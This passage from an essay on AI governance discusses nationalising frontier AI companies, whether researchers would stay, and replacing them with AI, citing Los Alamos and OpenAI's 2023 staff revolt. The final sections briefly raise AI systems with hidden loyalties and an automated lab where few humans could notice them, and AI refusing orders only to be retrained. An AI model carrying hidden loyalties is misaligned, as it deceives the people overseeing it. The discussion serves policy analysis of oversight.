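A monopoly can preserve some competition internally. In 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission set up a second bomb laboratory, at Livermore in California, partly to compete with Los Alamos. But the Commission paid for both, so neither laboratory could pursue an idea that the Commission refused to fund.

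### Would the staff stay?

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose turning the companies' research arms into something like national laboratories and bringing pay into line with the civil service. They accept that some dissatisfied employees would leave. They assume the companies have already failed, in which case other private employers might not be paying much either. A takeover of Anthropic at its December 2026 value would have meant much larger pay cuts.

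In November 2023, OpenAI risked suddenly losing most of its staff. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The board gave way within days. Under a ban, Microsoft could not have offered them frontier work, so employees would have less bargaining power. They could still move abroad or into another industry, and those with valuable shares could retire.

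Los Alamos is a more encouraging precedent for the state. Although many of its leading scientists returned to universities after the war, the laboratory designed the thermonuclear device that the United States tested in 1952. But it had seven years to rebuild and only one serious rival.

### Running a laboratory without its former employees

A government might replace departing researchers with AI. If it had taken over a leading company's models, it would already own the systems best able to help. Tadepalli's formula gives a rough idea of how much work the AI would need to do. If computing power did not change, the pace of progress would be proportional to labour^0.55, so losing half the researchers would cut it to 68 per cent of its former level, and losing nine-tenths would cut it to 28 per cent.

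The formula treats all researchers as interchangeable, but they aren't. A few people who know why earlier experiments failed may be worth more than dozens of others. To replace them, AI would have to match their judgement about what to try next as well as their programming. If it could do both, officials would no longer need to persuade researchers to stay.

Automating the laboratory would also remove people who might refuse an order or report an abuse. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. An automated laboratory would have few employees to protest, and fewer people able to notice the hidden loyalties that Davidson and Hadshar worry about. The AI itself might refuse some orders, but officials who controlled its weights could retrain it to obey.

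Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting any technical employee briefly halt a training run. This would offer little protection in a laboratory with only a few such employees, all chosen by the officials they were supposed to restrain. A legislature could require a minimum number of human researchers and legally protect those who refuse or report abuse. But the government would then have to persuade enough skilled people to stay, which is the problem automation was meant to solve.
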